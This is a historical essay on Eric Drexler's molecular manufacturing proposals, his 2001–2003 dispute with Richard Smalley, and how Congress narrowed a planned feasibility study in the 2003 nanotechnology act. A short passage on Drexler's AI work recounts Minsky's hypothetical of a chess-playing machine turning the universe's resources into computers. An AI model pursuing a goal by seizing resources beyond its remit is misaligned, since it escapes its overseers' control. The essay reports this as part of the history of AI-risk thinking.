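# How the nanotechnology disputes affected the reception of Eric Drexler's work on AI

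## Eric Drexler and molecular manufacturing

Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who proposed molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, so that the design determines where each atom goes. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public. In the early 2000s he argued publicly with the chemist Richard Smalley, and with leaders of the US government's nanotechnology programme, over whether the proposal could work, and the government funded other kinds of research. He later wrote about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, and at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation.

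Drexler's careers in nanotechnology and AI overlapped. He wrote about dangerous AI in the book that made his name in nanotechnology, and his doctoral supervisor was a founder of AI research. But his reputation rested on molecular manufacturing.

### From space colonies to protein machines

Drexler came to molecular machinery through his work on space. As a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he looked for someone who worked on extraterrestrial resources and found Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist with plans for space colonies. He took part in NASA's summer studies on the subject in 1975 and 1976 and helped O'Neill build a prototype mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher for moving material through space. His 1979 master's thesis was a design for a solar sail. When he published his first paper on molecular machinery in the *Proceedings of the National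 Academy of Sciences* in 1981, he still gave his address as MIT's Space Systems Laboratory.

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) starts with a limit on ordinary miniaturisation. Chipmakers carve small features into large pieces of matter and handle atoms in bulk, so the graininess of matter causes flaws as the features shrink. Living cells build up from individual molecules, and Drexler proposed that engineers also start with molecules.

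The ribosome, the structure in every living cell that makes proteins, is the best-known biological example of the machinery Drexler had in mind, according to Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves. It reads a strand of RNA, which carries a copy of a gene's instructions, three letters at a time, and for each triplet it joins a particular amino acid to a growing chain. The instructions fix the order of the parts, and the ribosome holds each part in place while the bond forms. Drexler wanted to escape some of the ribosome's limits. It makes only chains of amino acids, it works only in water, and its parts reach it by drifting.

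To get past those limits, Drexler proposed first designing new proteins, which bacteria could already make from synthetic genes. Some of these proteins would fit together into machines that could grip and move other molecules. He argued that nature already had the parts, and he listed them beside their factory equivalents, with collagen as cables, enzymes as clamps, and the rotary structure that turns a bacterium's tail as a motor. The protein machines would then build a second generation of machines from compact structures with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These would not need water or mild temperatures, and they could use reactions that would destroy a protein.

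The first step, designing a new protein, seemed impossible in 1981 because chemists could not predict how even a natural protein would fold from its sequence of amino acids. Drexler answered that an engineer needs only a few proteins that fold predictably and does not have to explain every natural one, as a scientist does. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, the engineer would still have some 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Natural proteins are also unusually hard to predict, because evolution tolerates mutations that weaken a fold until the protein is only just stable enough to work.

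This argument influenced the protein designer Carl Pabo, who followed Drexler's suggestions closely in a 1983 article in *Nature*. Pabo told the anthropologist Toumey, whose *Apostolic Succession* (2005) examines who influenced early nanotechnology, that Drexler was "a key source of my motivation" for thinking about the problem. Another protein designer, William DeGrado, told Toumey that he had read Drexler's paper only after starting his own design work, but regarded it as an early statement of the field's aims.

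The later steps were less well supported, since Drexler argued for them by analogy and did not offer detailed designs. People accept that someone could make a clock out of zirconium, he wrote, without waiting for a proof. He put the burden on sceptics, who would have to maintain that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build the next generation. He also warned that it would be "foolish to underestimate the time and effort" involved. The physicist Richard Jones, commenting on a blog post at The New Atlantis, admired how much Drexler had drawn from biology but thought he had drawn the wrong lessons. Physics in water at the scale of a ribosome differs from the physics of everyday machinery, so Jones saw a missing link between the ribosome and a tiny factory of cogs and gears. His objection concerns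 the second generation of machines, the subject of most of the later quarrel, and does not affect the argument about protein design.

Toumey counted only 56 citations of the paper in its first 13 years. This is weak evidence of hostility, because Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which nanotechnologists now treat as a founding text, received just 63 in the same years.

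### Assemblers, *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*

Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* for general readers. Its central idea is the assembler, a molecular-scale device something like an industrial robot arm. An assembler would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen place and time. This kind of chemistry is called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists rely on heat and the molecules' own properties to get the reaction they want. An assembler could select one bond among many identical ones by the bond's position.

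One assembler working alone would take far too long to make anything visible. Drexler therefore proposed early assemblers that could also copy themselves, and in the same book he warned of runaway replication, which he named "grey goo". He also used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading. The text said that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", but the heading was easier for critics such as Smalley to attack.

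In 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared, Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit meant to prepare society for advanced technologies. It held nanotechnology conferences from 1989 and set up prizes in Feynman's name in 1993. Drexler thus had a public following and an organisation before he had a doctorate. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve his plan of study, so he took the degree through the MIT Media Lab in 1991. His supervisor was Marvin Minsky, who had written the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and also advised the Foresight Institute. In *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995), the published text of a talk by Minsky on computing and molecular manufacturing, Drexler introduces Minsky and reports that he would rather be known that day as the inventor of a microscope than as a co-founder of AI.

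The thesis became *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book of nearly 600 pages that began as notes for a Stanford course. It supplied much of the physics missing from the 1981 paper, including how far thermal vibration would displace a molecular arm, how much energy the machinery would lose as heat, and how bearings and gears a few hundred atoms across would behave. The Association of American Publishers named it the best computer science book of the year.

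*Nanosystems* also moved the proposal from free-moving assemblers towards something more like a factory, with molecular machines fixed in place. As Freitas and Merkle describe the design, machinery would sort and orient small organic molecules supplied in solution. Ten stages of progressively larger machines would then join small parts into bigger ones, producing an object of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres across roughly once an hour. Drexler later called such a plant a nanofactory.

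In the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler explained that *Engines of Creation* had aimed to sketch the outer boundary of what might one day be possible, with a looser standard of proof. *Nanosystems* made a narrower case, for fewer materials and fewer products, and he meant it to persuade. He complained that people sometimes took a criticism of one book as a criticism of the other. The complaint is fair, though he was partly responsible for the confusion, since far more people read *Engines of Creation*, and that book made the subject exciting. One of the two interviewers was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

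### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" before Drexler did, in 1974, for very precise machining, including the polishing of glass. After 1986 most people who came across it did so through *Engines of Creation*, where it meant machines that build with atomic precision. Its meaning was already becoming less fixed by the summer of 1990, when Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990) debated the subject in the *Whole Earth Review*. Simson Garfinkel, the sceptic of the three, opened by saying that the word "means very different things to different people".

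Over the next decade chemists, materials scientists and chip engineers began using the word "nanotechnology" for nearly any work on structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, including fine powders, thin fibres and the features on computer chips. The number of US National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from the low tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003. Very little of this research was related to assemblers.

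Drexler and Stan Williams, who ran a nanoscale research group at Hewlett-Packard, gave different accounts of why the word "nanotechnology" spread. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, a paper he prepared for a working group of Britain's Royal Society, Drexler (2003) held that his own usage had given the word its aura of promise and danger, and that researchers had then applied it to work they were doing anyway. Williams told Toumey that he had named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word and its associations with Drexler, and that scientists adopted it only because the public already had. Both accounts can be true of different people. Researchers who wanted the excitement had a reason to borrow the term, and then a reason to deny any connection with Drexler.

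Some scientists firmly denied that Drexler had influenced them. Don Eigler of IBM, who in 1990 reported spelling out the company's name in individual atoms, wrote to Toumey that every practising scientist he knew considered Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Heinrich Rohrer, a co-inventor of the microscope that Eigler used, had once invited Drexler to IBM's laboratory in Zurich, but said that Drexler had had no influence on his work. Toumey published these replies in 2005, after Drexler's public exchange with Smalley, so they may reflect the damage done by that quarrel as well as the opinions of the 1980s and 1990s that led to it. Toumey had also written mainly to people who build instruments and nanoscale materials, whereas the admirers of Drexler he found were protein designers.

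Drexler responded by giving up the word "nanotechnology". From the early 1990s he called his own goal "molecular manufacturing". In the Royal Society paper he accepted that "nanotechnology" should follow general usage. He saw one advantage in this, since blanket fear of nanotechnology made no sense if the term covered ordinary computer chips. He now suggested "zettatechnology" for his own goal, after the prefix for 10²¹, roughly the number of separately designed parts in a product large enough to hold. The name did not catch on, and by 2015 he was using "atomically precise manufacturing", which means much the same as "molecular manufacturing".

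The new labels came too late to separate the two meanings of "nanotechnology." As Drexler pointed out, the public's main fears were still about the older meaning, while laboratories were spending their budgets on the newer one. That gave working scientists a practical reason to want his version excluded from the field, whatever they thought of its chemistry.

### AI in the early work

Drexler was thinking about AI well before the disputes. His 1981 paper included an estimate that molecular technology could pack at least 10¹⁵ computing elements into a cubic centimetre. In *Engines of Creation* he discussed AI at length as a subject in its own right, and named "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together as threats to people and to life on Earth.

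In a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) dated his concern with AI risk to about 1977, when he started studying molecular technology. He also recalled a conversation with Minsky around 1990 about how large goals lead to smaller ones. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a step towards getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might likewise turn the resources of the universe into computers. Around the same time, Drexler had outlined some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems. Minsky told him to write them up, but he put it off for more than two decades.

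Drexler told the story again in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), and said he had only just written up developed versions of those ideas. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the resulting report published through FHI, proposes that general AI capability could come from many task-focused services rather than one agent with its own goals. The 1977 date and the conversation with Minsky rest on his memory decades later. The 1986 book is firmer evidence because it was in print long before AI risk became a respectable subject or he had a dispute with Smalley to live down.

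In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that now it was the other way round. He was describing a change in which subjects were acceptable, and did not say that his own history had hurt him. In *About the Author* on his website, Drexler presents his AI work as building on his molecular work, beginning with the 1981 paper.

The nanotechnology disputes may have made Drexler's AI work seem marginal, as the next big idea of a man whose last one the scientific mainstream had rejected. His history with nanotechnology may instead have given him authority, because he had spent decades thinking about a powerful technology before anyone could build it. It may also have mattered little, with readers judging the AI work on its arguments. Few readers have written about how this history affected their judgment, so any answer relies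 on inference.

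## The exchange with Richard Smalley, 2001–2003

Richard Smalley (1943–2005), a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, closed cages of carbon atoms. He also campaigned for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the programme that has coordinated US government funding of nanoscale research since 2000. He expected almost as much from nanotechnology as Drexler did, but he thought it would have to come from chemistry rather than tiny robots.

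The disagreement began amicably. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility*, Bishop (1997) quoted Smalley as granting that Drexler's robot assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above a nanometre. His doubts concerned the cubic nanometre where the bonds form. Smalley argued the point with Ralph Merkle, a colleague of Drexler's, at a Foresight Institute conference, and the two reportedly continued over dinner. His tone hardened after the NNI was created. In remarks for a federal report on nanotechnology's social implications, he called self-copying robots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*.

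### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case to a wide public in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. Under the title, the magazine asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and replied, "The simple answer is never".

Atoms near a forming bond all affect one another, so a machine that adds one atom has to control its neighbours too. Smalley counted five to fifteen atoms in an ordinary reaction, all within a region about a nanometre across, and supposed that an assembler would need an arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. In his "sticky fingers" problem, an atom bonds to the arm that carries it, and the arm often cannot release it in the right place. He considered both problems unavoidable. Finney posted excerpts from the article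 to a mailing list that August and thought it contained nothing new for people who knew Smalley's earlier criticisms (Finney 2001, *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*).

Smalley's wording in the 1997 passage was more exact. Three numbers fix an atom's position, so an arrangement of ten atoms takes thirty. Chemists picture the energy of every possible arrangement as a landscape with that many dimensions. Stable molecules lie in its valleys, and a reaction is a path over a pass from one valley to another. An arm with a rigid grip on a molecule controls six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. The rest depend on how the atoms interact, and Smalley saw no way to ensure that the atoms would end up in the right valley. This version of the argument does not depend on fingers, and it outlasted the rest of the exchange.

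### How long one assembler would take

In the same article, Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or 19 million years, to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in a mole of product, about 30 grams in his example. He then supposed that the assembler could copy itself. If it consisted of a billion atoms, it would make a copy in one second, and the population would double every second. After a minute there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, or about 10¹⁸, which together could make 30 grams in 0.6 milliseconds.

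The Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* records that Drexler and seven co-authors replied later in 2001 through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. They pointed out that *Nanosystems* assumed a million placements a second. At Smalley's speed, a thousand times faster, they wrote, diamond-like machinery would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. They took the discrepancy as a sign that he had not properly understood the proposal.

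They were right about the figure, but the lower speed makes a lone assembler look even worse:

| | A billion placements a second (Smalley) | A million placements a second (*Nanosystems*) |
|---|---|---|
| One machine makes a mole of product | 19 million years | 19 billion years |
| A billion-atom machine copies itself | 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| Sixty doublings | 1 minute | about 17 hours |
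| 10¹⁸ machines make a mole of product | 0.6 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds |

Nineteen billion years is longer than the age of the universe. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a design study for a molecular manufacturing plant, gives a similar estimate of more than a billion years for one gram. Any version of molecular manufacturing therefore needs vast numbers of machines working at once. The plant in *Nanosystems*, which would produce about a kilogram an hour, would need about 10¹⁶ machines if each placement added a single carbon atom.

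In *Engines of Creation*, those machines came from free-moving assemblers that copied themselves. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, an ally of Drexler's, accepted Smalley's point about the lone assembler. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he wrote that making trillions of machines at reasonable cost "will require the nanobots to make themselves". Drexler was moving away from this idea, towards factories that build factories. In 2004 he published a paper arguing that large-scale manufacture did not need self-copying machines, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

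### What the ribosome proves

The 2001 rebuttal also responded to Smalley's "fingers" objection. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tool brings up the other, and fifteen arms aren't needed. Freitas and Merkle, who both signed the rebuttal, restated the case in 2004 and cited a 1999 experiment in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. The experiment shows that one "finger" can be enough, though Ho and Lee worked on a silver surface at 13 kelvin and made one bond at a time.

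Freitas and Merkle added a fallback in which ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms and the machine would only have to assemble them. Smalley was poorly placed to object, since he had already accepted that robots could handle objects larger than a nanometre. His concession did not extend to a machine that makes the parts itself.

Drexler and his colleagues answered the sticky-fingers objection by arguing that even if some reactions are unworkable, others may still work. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which releases every protein it finishes. They argued that if the fat-fingers and sticky-fingers problems were fundamental, the ribosome could not work either.

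The ribosome example answers Smalley's 2001 argument, because one working example refutes a claim of general impossibility. It gives much less support to the machinery in *Nanosystems*, which Drexler designed to escape the ribosome's limits. One of those limits is speed. A bacterial ribosome adds about twenty amino acids a second, while Drexler's design performs a million operations a second, about 50,000 times as many. According to *Nature's Way*, a university teaching page, natural enzymes get round the sticky-fingers limit but are "ridiculously complicated" by the standards of synthetic catalysis.

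Freitas and Merkle observed that one workable design is enough to prove something possible, while proving it impossible requires ruling out every design. This is a good reason to distrust claims that something can never be built. But their own side had not proved its case by this standard either, since nobody had produced a complete design for an assembler, as Kurzweil admitted.

### The open letters of 2003

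Smalley did not reply to the rebuttal in print, and on 16 April 2003 Drexler wrote him an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. Drexler accused Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work by attacking a "straw man". He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never gripping single atoms, and that "like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and ended by citing Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

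The record mostly supports Drexler in the dispute over "fingers". His 1981 paper, as Freitas and Merkle quote it, described devices that would "move molecular objects" and position them with atomic precision. But Smalley was attacking a cruder, popular idea of an assembler, which he had not invented. Even Kurzweil, writing in Drexler's defence, described an arm whose tip could grasp "a molecular fragment, or even a single atom". Readers of *Scientific American* were more likely to know the popular idea than the one in *Nanosystems*.

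Smalley promised an answer within a few weeks. After more than two months without one, Drexler (2003) compared three of Smalley's public statements in a second open letter, *Toward closure*, dated 2 July. In 1999 Smalley had looked forward to building things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he had written that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". By March 2003 he was again describing an ultimate nanotechnology that built one atom at a time, with molecular perfection. Drexler asked whether Smalley had changed his mind.

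The inconsistency is mostly one of wording. Smalley did want perfect products, and MIT Technology Review quoted his dream of materials "perfect down to the last atom". But a chemist can want that and still expect ordinary reactions to place the atoms, as they do when a carbon nanotube grows. In the July letter, Drexler defined his own goal as control over where each atom ends up in the product. By that definition, the two men shared a goal and disagreed about the means. Drexler also described the damage in the letter, writing that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective" in changing how people perceived the issue.

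### The four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*

The exchange reached its largest professional audience on 1 December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, made it the cover story. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters: Drexler's from April, Smalley's reply, Drexler's response and a final letter from Smalley. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed the Act that gave federal nanotechnology research its legal framework.

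Smalley began his first letter by apologising for any offence. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was the "trigger event" that started his own work in nanotechnology, and he thanked Drexler for founding the Foresight Institute. He then extended the fingers argument from atoms to molecules, reasoning that controlling a molecular building block would take even more fingers because it has several atoms to keep in line.

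Smalley turned next to enzymes, partly because he misread Drexler. Drexler had compared assemblers with enzymes and ribosomes because none of them has fingers. Smalley took him to mean that an assembler would use something like an enzyme to do its chemistry, and asked where the enzymes would come from and how the robot would replace damaged ones. He then posed what the philosopher Otávio Bueno calls "Smalley's dilemma" in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004). If the assembler works in water, he argued, it cannot make anything that water would destroy, or steel, silicon and most of the other materials of modern industry. If it works without water, it needs "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Smalley asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

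Drexler's answer was mostly about engineering. In a nanofactory, he wrote, conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, without enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that, for suitably chosen reactants, the machinery could carry out a million steps a second about as reliably as a computer performs switching operations. He called again for a review, and warned that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

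Bueno judges that Drexler addressed neither side of the dilemma and retreated from chemistry into mechanics. Parts of Drexler's letter do read that way, since much of it concerns systems engineering and it names no specific reaction. But Bueno goes too far in treating the proposal as free of chemistry. Drexler cited chemical vapour deposition, an established process that grows diamond from a gas without water, and proposed adding positional control to such reactions. The magazine also printed a diagram of one reaction he had in mind. A tool carries a small, highly reactive carbon fragment to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the fragment inserts itself. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds still holding the fragment to it, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind. At least on paper, this motion answers the sticky fingers problem.

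### Whether enzyme-like chemistry needs water

Smalley had written that enzymes and ribosomes "can only work in water". Kurzweil disputed this within hours of publication, citing a 1984 paper in *Science* by A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov. He wrote that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents and that some act on vapours with no liquid at all.

This is a sound correction to Smalley's sentence, but it does little to support Drexler's case. Enzymes in organic solvents usually keep a thin layer of water around them and often work much more slowly, and cells have to make them in water. An enzyme that tolerates a dry solvent also doesn't build diamond. Drexler hinted at a better reply to the second half of Smalley's dilemma, which is that chemists already make silicon and diamond without water or enzymes. But they could not yet choose the site of each reaction across a large structure.

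Smalley narrowed his claim in his final letter. He now argued that the assembler's arm would need an enzyme-like tool, and that any such tool would need a liquid medium, which for the enzymes "we know about" was water. He gave no reason why a tool that did an enzyme's job could not work without a liquid.

### The "very, very short list"

Smalley made his strongest argument in his last letter. He conceded that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had already proposed that designers choose different conditions or a different product whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable conditions and products would be anything but "a very, very short list".

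By this point Drexler and Smalley were arguing about how many reactions would work, rather than whether any could. Transition-state theory, which Drexler cited, offers a way to approach that question. A reaction's rate falls exponentially as its energy barrier rises, and at room temperature each extra 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes it about ten times slower. To copy a billion-atom machine with about one atom out of place, an assembler would need an error rate near one in a billion. Other things being equal, every wrong reaction would then have to face a barrier some 50 kilojoules per mole higher than the right one, about a seventh of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond. Only some pairs of reactants will meet that condition. Drexler's claim therefore depends mostly on his phrase "suitably chosen reactants", and Smalley was right to press him on it.

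Smalley did not estimate the list's length or cite any work on it. Freitas and Merkle could point to proposed reactions using two, three and four molecular tools, and to a growing number of calculations and microscope experiments. Most of that work dealt with specific reactions on specific surfaces. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a later forum review, describes the research that has continued since.

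A short list of workable reactions would rule out the near-universal assembler that many readers found in *Engines of Creation*. It would be less of a problem for *Nanosystems*, because a factory that made only diamond-like parts might need just a handful of reactions, repeated many times. Neither man drew this distinction in the exchange, although it might have narrowed their dispute.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk he gave to about 700 school students near Houston. He had read 30 of the essays they wrote beforehand. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help undo the harm. The accusation had no bearing on whether assemblers could work, but it explains much of his urgency. Each man thought the other was endangering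 support for the field. In April, Drexler had accused Smalley of trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility.

### Verdicts at the time

Most of those who declared Drexler the winner were already on his side. Kurzweil, a protégé of Drexler's supervisor Marvin Minsky, found Smalley's last letter "short on specifics and science and long on imprecise metaphors". Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the effects of molecular manufacturing, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why molecular manufacturing could not work, according to the Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*. Phoenix was working with Drexler on the 2004 paper about self-copying. Their technical points still deserve consideration, and several are correct, but their opinions are weak evidence of how neutral scientists received the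 exchange.

James von Ehr's verdict is more telling, since he had founded a company, Zyvex, to build assemblers. He thought Drexler had only hurt himself by taking on someone of Smalley's rank in what he called a "pissing match". Von Ehr was talking about standing, and an engineer known mainly for a popular book had little standing to gain from a quarrel with a Nobel laureate in a chemists' magazine. Howard Lovy, a journalist who covered the industry, wrote in *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) that Smalley "has won in the public arena", with help from Lovy's own publication, while Drexler had always been ahead in the popular one.

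In *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006), Steven Edwards doubted that the exchange had much scientific importance. He complained that *Nanosystems* contained no blueprint for an assembler. Drexler described a manipulator arm of about four million atoms without specifying which atoms they were or how anyone would put them together. The design did have this gap, and *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, which describes the same arm, excludes the base, controls and power supply from the four million atoms. Edwards thought the dispute mattered enormously to its participants but was "mainly an entertaining academic diversion" to most nanotechnologists. If so, many researchers may have come away with a vague impression that Drexler was controversial and no firm opinion about mechanosynthesis.

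The exchange did not shut Drexler out of professional life. When cancer treatment kept Smalley from travelling to an industry conference, the organisers invited Drexler to open the nanotechnology session in his place. A Semiconductor Digest columnist who described the invitation found it ironic, but considered both men visionaries who had contributed a great deal to the field.

### Two camps and two standards of proof

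Later scholars were more interested in how the dispute took shape than in who had won. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied the role of "para-scientific" media, their term for publications with close ties to scientific journals that also address other kinds of experts. They argue that people at these magazines hosted the quarrel and also drew Drexler and Smalley into an effort to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

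*Scientific American* printed articles by Drexler and Smalley in the same 2001 issue, along with a column on "nano nonsense and cryonics", according to the Foresight Institute's *Special issue of Scientific American devoted to nanotech*. Two years later Baum asked whether devices could position atoms and molecules "in almost any environment", and wrote that Drexler's assemblers would build "anything". Drexler had disclaimed the idea that assemblers could build anything in 1986, and by 2003 he was proposing a closed factory with a controlled interior. Baum's yes-or-no question about the most extreme version of the proposal left out the possibility that some mechanosynthesis would work and most would not.

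The magazines did not create the conflict, though, and Kaplan and Radin acknowledge that both men were pursuing their own ends. Smalley had been calling the idea a fantasy before his *Scientific American* article appeared, and Drexler sent his April letter to journalists. Both wanted an audience, and the magazine format drew attention to their least careful statements.

Bueno argues that the two men lacked common standards for judging the question. Drexler, as an engineer, set out to show that a class of devices broke no physical law, even if nobody yet knew how to build one. Smalley, as a chemist, wanted something that a laboratory could produce, detect and control before he would call it possible. A careful theoretical design was a result by Drexler's standard but hardly a start by Smalley's, so each man could think that the other had failed to answer him.

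Bueno then looks for common ground in instruments. Both men accepted that building an assembler would require instruments able to control matter at the nanoscale. From this, Bueno infers that Smalley's demand for detectable results was the more adequate approach, though he grants that this does not vindicate Smalley's criticism of Drexler. The inference is weak, because needing an instrument to build something is different from needing it to judge whether the thing is possible. Drexler's comparison with spaceflight calculations made before Sputnik illustrates the difference. Bueno is more persuasive about why the letters settled nothing, but the gap between the two men's standards was narrower than he suggests. Calculation and experiment could address how many reactions would work, whichever standard one preferred.

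In *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?* (2004), the historian and philosopher Bensaude-Vincent valued the controversy for exposing assumptions that scientists usually leave unstated. She noted that both sides described living things as machines but had very different ideas of what a machine is.

The cover story also presented Drexler's two subjects, nanotechnology and AI, together to chemists. Baum's introduction quoted his 1986 warning about assemblers and thinking machines and mentioned his time as an affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A reader who sided with Smalley could easily have dismissed the warnings about both, though no published response from a chemist records anyone doing so. Kurzweil, by contrast, wrote that Smalley was inferring impossibility from present limitations, a mistake Kurzweil said he repeatedly met among critics of AI.

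## How US nanotechnology policy left out molecular manufacturing

In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Three weeks later the US House of Representatives voted for one. Before the bill became law in December, Congress replaced the review with a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists could already do.

### The study the House voted for

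The NNI began as an executive branch initiative. In February 2003, Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced a bill to give it a basis in law. The bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003), is usually called H.R. 766.

That April the House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society. Two of the four witnesses were on Drexler's side: Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, and Ray Kurzweil. A third ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, where Smalley worked. On 1 May the committee met to amend the bill, H.R. 766. David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible, and the committee adopted it by voice vote (House Committee on Science, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003)).

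The resulting provision was headed "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". It would have required reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and survey the relevant research within three years. They would then have tried to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if it was, estimated when it might work on a commercial scale and recommended a research agenda. The bill did not define molecular manufacturing, so the reviewers would have had some freedom in choosing what to judge, but they could hardly have followed those instructions by studying only powders and coatings.

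The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19. According to the American Institute of Physics news report *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), the debate centred on possible harms to society. None of the four floor amendments the report describes concerned Wu's study.

### Three added words

The Senate had its own bill, S. 189, sponsored by Ron Wyden and George Allen. Neither the original text nor the version approved by the Senate Commerce Committee, both printed in the *Congressional Record* (2003), provided for a study of molecular manufacturing. The two chambers then negotiated a substitute, which the Senate passed on 18 November without a recorded vote. President Bush signed it on 3 December as Public Law 108-153, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003).

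The House bill had called for a study of whether "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" was feasible. The Act added "molecular self-assembly for" before that phrase and dropped the bill's instructions about barriers, consensus, timing and a research agenda.

In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid collide at random and settle into the most stable arrangement. Their shapes determine the result. For example, the proteins and RNA of a bacterial ribosome will come together in a test tube under the right conditions. Drexler and Smalley agreed that molecules could assemble themselves, but disagreed about whether a machine could put the parts in place instead. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, therefore argued in early 2004 that the new wording had made the study useless.

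Congress also changed a second study, on safety. The House had listed the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" among its topics. The Act left that out but kept "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature. Congress had dropped the study most likely to establish whether anyone could build self-copying machines, but it still asked whether the country needed guidelines for them.

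| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing, with a timeframe and research agenda if feasible | Molecular self-assembly |
| Safety study | Self-replicating machines, molecular manufacturing and AI, among other topics | Self-replicating machines and AI, among other topics |
| AI among societal concerns | "nonhuman intelligence" | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |

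The letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* cannot have caused the change, because the magazine published them on 1 December, after the Senate had passed the new text. Smalley's earlier attacks could have influenced it, but the official documents contain no explanation for the change.

### Who wanted the change

The main evidence about who sought the change is a report in The New Atlantis, a journal that wanted Congress to reinstate the study. Drexler's supporters had blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for mainstream nanotechnology companies. According to the journal, an Alliance official had admitted to a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. McCain chaired the Commerce Committee and co-sponsored the substitute.

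This account is second-hand, and both the official and the reporter are unnamed. It is still fairly good evidence that the Alliance made the request, since the official had little to gain by saying so, but weaker evidence that the request decided the matter. McCain's committee had never put the study in its own bill, so the senators only had to resist a House provision. Wyden told the Senate that the Alliance supported the substitute, which is consistent with the request having been decisive or not.

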